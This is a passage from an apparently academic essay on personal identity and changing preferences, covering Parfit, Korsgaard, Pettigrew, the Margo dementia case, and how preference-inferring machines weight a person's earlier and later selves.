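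Parfit (1993) later gave a two-premise version of the argument that identity is not what matters in survival. The first premise is that identity holds only between a thing and itself, so one person cannot be identical to two people. The second is that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two. Parfit thought that continuity and connectedness matter instead. An animalist could accept the argument and still insist that we are organisms, as long as she added that being the same organism is not what gives people reason to care about their future.

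Parfit used the imaginary case of division to question how much identity matters in real cases. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, psychological connectedness has degrees, and it usually declines over the decades. If connectedness is part of what matters, what matters may also decline.

### The nobleman and his wife

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

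Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, unless something clouds his judgement, as when a smoker who made a friend promise to refuse him cigarettes demands one. The middle-aged nobleman is lucid, but his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and only his later self is offering to release her. Parfit finds her view intelligible. He similarly suggests that a convict who now has little connection with himself at the time of the crime deserves less punishment, much as an accomplice deserves less for a smaller part. He says that his view of identity supports such claims but does not entail them.

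But if the older man is in effect someone else, then the young man gave away another man's land. The wife may owe loyalty to the husband of her youth, but that does not show that he had the right to dispose of an inheritance that only his successor would receive. The more the two selves differ, the more reason she has to think that the older man cannot release her, but the difference also weakens the younger man's justification for binding him.

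### Does a weaker connection mean a weaker claim?

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a rational person cares equally about every part of her future, allowing only for uncertainty. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, denies this. He agrees, for the sake of argument, that it is irrational to care less about next year merely because it is further off. But he thinks people may reasonably care less when an important relation is weaker, and the relations that make up personal identity usually weaken over long periods.

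A defender of Sidgwick can reply that all of my future is equally mine. Parfit compares this to the claim that all my relatives are equally my relatives. That claim is true in a sense, since even the birds outside his window are very distant cousins, but nobody thinks the birds should inherit as much as his children.

Suppose a man of 25 can have something worth 10 to him now at a cost of 12 to himself at 45.

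| Weight he gives his later self | Gain now | Weighted cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −3.6 | +6.4 |

At equal weights he should refuse, but he should accept if he gives his later self any weight below about 0.83, such as 0.3.

Parfit claims only that it need not be irrational for the man to use a lower weight. Someone who thinks a normal life always has enough connectedness to justify equal concern is not irrational either. The degree of connectedness also does not determine the exact weight. Even if beliefs could be counted, a man who shared 30% of his with his later self would not have to care 30% as much about him.

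The argument also barely applies to short periods. Parfit thinks that a person's connections to herself in five minutes are not significantly closer than her connections to herself in five days, and perhaps no closer than those to herself in five years. Designers therefore can't use the argument on many of the conflicts that trouble them. For example, Ruth ordered fruit a week ahead and wanted cake on the day, but she was about equally connected to herself on both occasions.

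Most importantly, a choice can be rational and still be wrong. Parfit suggests that morality may have to cover what prudence no longer does, so that it would be wrong to impose a large burden on one's old age for the sake of a smaller benefit now. This seems to be the right reason to deny that weaker connectedness means weaker claims. The weight of 0.3 describes how much the young man cares about his older self, but the older man will still lose 12. If the older man is like a different person, the choice is even harder to justify, because people usually may not gain 10 by making someone else lose 12. A helper who serves both of them has even less reason to use the young man's discount, since the helper is no more closely connected to one than to the other.

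The philosopher Arif Ahmed raises a practical objection to the discounting Parfit allows. He argues that someone who discounts this way will reverse some of her choices as the dates approach, like the person who plans to wait for a second apple and then does not. A trader who knew this could offer her a series of swaps that she would accept one by one, leaving her worse off than if she had refused them all. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) agrees that she can be exploited but denies that this makes her irrational.

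### Do people care less about a self they feel distant from?

Psychologists have tested whether people reason as Parfit says they may. In 2003 Shane Frederick found no clear link between how similar people expected to be to their future selves and how patient they were, but later studies did. Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips reported in 2010 that people discounted future rewards more steeply over periods in which they expected their connectedness to fall faster. Their participants also tended to think that fictional characters due to go through a life-changing event should receive good things before it rather than after.

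Those results don't show which causes which, since impatient people might think less about the future. Bartels and Oleg Urminsky therefore tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. In a study published in 2011, they gave students who were about to graduate a short text saying either that graduation changes the core of a person's identity or that it leaves the core much the same. Students who read that they would change were more likely to choose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later.

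Hal Hershfield and colleagues measured how connected people feel to their future selves, using pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. One circle stood for the present self and the other for the future self. In 2009 they reported that people who chose pairs with more overlap had built up more savings and other assets. In a 2011 experiment they used virtual reality to show some people a digitally aged version of their own face. When asked to divide an imaginary $1,000, those people put about $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for people who had seen their present face. The aged face may have made old age more vivid without making people feel closer to their future selves, so this experiment is weaker evidence about connectedness than the graduation study.

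The experiments make it fairly likely that feeling connected to one's later self affects patience. They do not show that people who feel distant from their later selves are right to give them less weight. The graduation study is a reason for caution. If reading a paragraph can change how much weight someone gives her future, then a record of her choices partly reflects what she had just read. A lender would also have a reason to tell customers how much they are going to change.

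### Acting as one person

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard replied to Parfit that the unity of a person should be sought in agency rather than in experience. She is willing to suppose that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experience as the woman who will have her body in twenty years, but she argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that woman as the same agent.

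Korsgaard begins with what unifies a person at a single moment. The two halves of the brain can sometimes work separately after surgeons cut the main bridge between them. If one half sent orders to embrace someone and the other sent orders to push that person away, neither would achieve much. A person has only one body to act with, so she has to settle her conflicts somehow. When she deliberates, she also thinks of herself as something over and above her desires that chooses which of them to act on.

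The same reasoning applies over time, because most of what people care about, such as pursuing a career or bringing up a child, takes time. A woman who sees herself as training to be a doctor already identifies with the doctor she will become, and she could not describe what she is doing today without referring to that future. In Korsgaard's words, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit liked to compare a person to a nation, whose history can break up into periods, but Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which a nation creates by adopting a way to make decisions and plan together.

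This changes which connections matter. A belief someone has kept since childhood without examining it connects her to her past less than one she has thought through and endorsed. A drastic change need not threaten her identity if she brought it about herself. For example, she could take a drug to overcome her cowardice and keep her identity, if she wanted courage and decided to take the drug. A surgeon who made the same change without asking her would break the connection.

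On Korsgaard's view, then, the nobleman's wife should ask how her husband lost his ideals. If he argued himself out of them, he is still the author of his life, and it is hard to see why he cannot release her. If he lost them gradually through comfort, without noticing, his request has less authority. This also gives a reason to object when a recommender system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since the change came from the system rather than from him. The two kinds of change are not always easy to tell apart. Korsgaard sets aside people changed by tragedy, and most people's convictions come partly from their own reasoning and partly from the people around them.

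In *Personal identity and practical reason*, Anomaly (2008) argues that Kantian replies to Parfit fail. One weakness of Korsgaard's argument is that it gives people a reason to identify with some future self but no way to determine how much that self should count. A man who plans to live fast and die at fifty acts as one agent over time, but he may leave nothing for his later self if he lives to seventy. The argument is weakest for people who can no longer make or follow plans.

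### Taking a vote among one's selves

Pettigrew spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued, and came to think of himself as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes rating each possible future by a weighted average of the ratings that a person's past, present and future selves would give it, and combining these averages with the person's current beliefs about how likely each future is.

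Aneri, one of Pettigrew's invented characters, can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values directing her own work and would now find police work frustrating, but she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more.

| | Aneri's rating now | Her rating after police training |
|---|---|---|
| Police work | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation work | 5 | 1 |

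If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same and she still rates it at 5. If we ignore her past selves and weight her present and future selves equally, police work scores 6.5 and conservation 5, so she should join the police. If her present self gets more than five-sevenths of the weight, she should choose conservation.

Pettigrew counts only how each self rates the life that contains it, so he ignores the 1 in the table, which is the rating a police officer would give to a life she did not lead. This helps with a puzzle in Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the paper that Pettigrew regards as closest to his own approach. Someone is wondering whether to marry and knows that, whichever she does, she will wish she had done the other, so asking what she will prefer cannot settle the choice. Bykvist's answer is, roughly, to ask how strongly she would favour each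 life while living it. If she would rate marriage at 6 when married and single life at 3 when single, she should marry, even though as a wife she would rate single life at 8.

Past selves are harder to include. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that desires a person no longer has should count for nothing, but Pettigrew disagrees in some cases. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics, and on the same day a band and a university each offer her a place. Her younger selves may have stayed at home to study while their friends went bowling, so that she would later have a choice. Pettigrew argues that someone who has justly benefited from another's sacrifice owes some weight to that person's wishes, and that the same holds between one's selves. If the younger Blandine studied only to get what she herself wanted later, her studying was an investment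 rather than a sacrifice, and the present Blandine doesn't owe her wishes any weight because of it.

### Can two selves use the same scale?

Averages make sense only if the ratings are on the same scale. Economists measure how strongly someone wants a thing by the risks she would take to get it, but this fixes her ratings only relative to one another. Halving all the police officer's ratings, to 5 for police work and 0.5 for conservation, would change none of her choices or gambles. It would change the advice to Aneri, because police work would then average 4 and lose to conservation if her present self has any weight. The advice therefore depends on how the two selves' scales compare, which can't be inferred from either self's choices.

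One way to compare the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the score of his lemon ice cream by imagining a torture worse than any he had thought of before, because the torture would become the new 0 and everything else would score higher. Another way is to find something both selves value equally, such as the ice cream, and use it as a shared point on their scales. But a full description of any outcome includes Aneri's job, so once her values have changed, she rates every outcome differently.

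Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in value. Aneri might judge that a life in the police has gained as much value for her as a larger house would once have added. Two judgements of this kind are enough to put her past and present values on the same scale. This is less demanding than asking how intensely she wants something, but she has to remember accurately how much she used to care. People may not be good at this, since some will defend a photograph they did not choose as if they had chosen it.

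In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they value. If so, Aneri cannot know that she will rate police work at 10, because she cannot imagine being the person who does the rating. She could ask serving officers or consult a survey, but Paul replies that someone who makes a life-changing choice by looking up how similar people felt afterwards does not choose authentically. That seems too strict for careers, where most people would call such research sensible, but some critics have a similar objection to predicting a patient's wishes from those of other patients.

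Later approval does not settle the matter either, as the converted Bob showed. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass Sunstein have raised the same worry about nudges that lead to experiences of this kind. Pettigrew's averages avoid relying on the later self alone by giving the earlier self a weight, which he leaves people a good deal of freedom to choose.

### Dementia and the earlier self

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mystery novels by skipping from page to page, painted the same picture over and over, enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, and was one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed after becoming demented. He asked what doctors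 should do if she then caught pneumonia.

Dworkin thought they should respect the directive. He distinguished people's interest in enjoyable experiences from their "critical" interests, which concern whether their life as a whole goes as they think it should. A woman who cared above all about her independence might reasonably think that years of contented dependence would spoil the life she had made. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so Dworkin held that the last view she formed keeps its authority, and that her present pleasure counts but does not override it.

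The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered that doctors should attend to the patient as she is now. Margo seems to enjoy her life, and doctors would be letting her die to honour wishes she no longer has or understands. Dresser also doubted that healthy people know enough about dementia to make that decision in advance, or that most of them care as much about their life as a whole as Dworkin supposed. Many take one day at a time and may have signed a form without much thought.

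Parfit's view seems at first to strengthen her case, because if little connects Margo to the woman who signed the directive, it begins to look like a stranger's. The usual reply is that directives would then fail in the very cases people write them for. Other theories of identity, including animalism, imply that Margo signed the directive herself. So does the theory of Jeff McMahan, whom *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* (Ott, 2009) discusses alongside Dworkin. McMahan thinks that a person survives as long as enough of her brain keeps working to sustain consciousness.

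Even so, this does not show that doctors should follow the directive. People can change their minds about a directive they signed, and the dispute is over whether Margo's present contentment counts as a change of mind. Dworkin and Dresser could agree about who she is and still disagree about whether to treat her pneumonia.

In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska questioned what Dworkin said about patients' abilities. She argued that a person can value something without surveying her whole life. She has to think that it is worth caring about and that to stop caring would be a loss or a mistake. What she values usually also affects how she thinks of herself. Many people with moderate dementia can value things in this sense. Jaworska discussed Dr B, a patient who took great pride in helping with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He could not have organised the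 research, and perhaps could not have said what day it was, but he knew what he thought was worthwhile, and other people could do the planning for him.

Jaworska's position is the most useful for learning from behaviour, because it points to something an observer could look for. If Margo only reaches for her paints, that shows she wants them. If she is proud of a picture, upset when she spoils one or annoyed when someone calls painting a way to pass the time, she probably values it, and so has a present view to weigh against her directive. A preference assessment like Sam's would miss this difference, because it records only what he reaches for. Jaworska's argument helps less with patients who can no longer value anything. For them the choice is still between Dworkin's respect for their earlier wishes and Dresser's concern for their present comfort, though most would want nurses to treat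 their pain whatever they had signed.

The evidence a machine uses also affects whose preferences it infers. A predictor trained on a patient's old emails infers what she wanted when she wrote them, while one that tracks her smiles and frowns by camera infers what she wants now. Whoever chooses between these tools is largely choosing between Dworkin's view and Dresser's, perhaps unknowingly.

### Pooling a lifetime of choices

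The usual methods of inferring preferences treat all of a person's choices as evidence about a single reward function. Suppose a woman orders meat at nine restaurant meals out of ten in her thirties and a vegetarian dish at nine out of ten in her fifties. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, her reward for meat is 2.2 higher than for the vegetarian dish in the first period and 2.2 lower in the second. A machine that pools equal numbers of meals from each period will infer that she is indifferent, although she had a clear preference in both periods.

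If she ate out three times as often in her thirties, meat makes up 70% of the pooled orders, and the machine will infer that she mildly prefers it. Her younger self gets more weight because she went to more restaurants then. In online services, the older self probably gets more weight, since most people leave far more data behind now than they did twenty years ago. Neither difference in the amount of data justifies giving one self more say than the other.

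Splitting the record into periods removes the false average. A method that looks for the fewest changes in reward could find the year she gave up meat. That would leave two rankings and no rule for combining them, and the theories of identity do not supply one. Under animalism she is one person throughout, but this does not settle how much each period matters. Parfit permits unequal weights without requiring them, Korsgaard asks how the change came about, and Pettigrew's formula leaves the weights unspecified. Carroll and colleagues cite Parfit when they suggest that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change.

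The weights hardly matter for tonight's dinner, because only the woman in her fifties will eat it. The same is true of most of what people ask machines to do, and for those tasks a machine should follow the latest reliable evidence of what she wants. The weights matter when a later self has to live with an earlier self's decision, as with a pension, a tattoo or a directive about dementia. A designer who lets the data set the weights is still choosing them, and it would be better to ask the woman, while she can answer, how far she wants her present wishes to bind her later on. Her answer would be good evidence of what she wants now, although, like the young nobleman, she would be answering for a later self she does not yet know.
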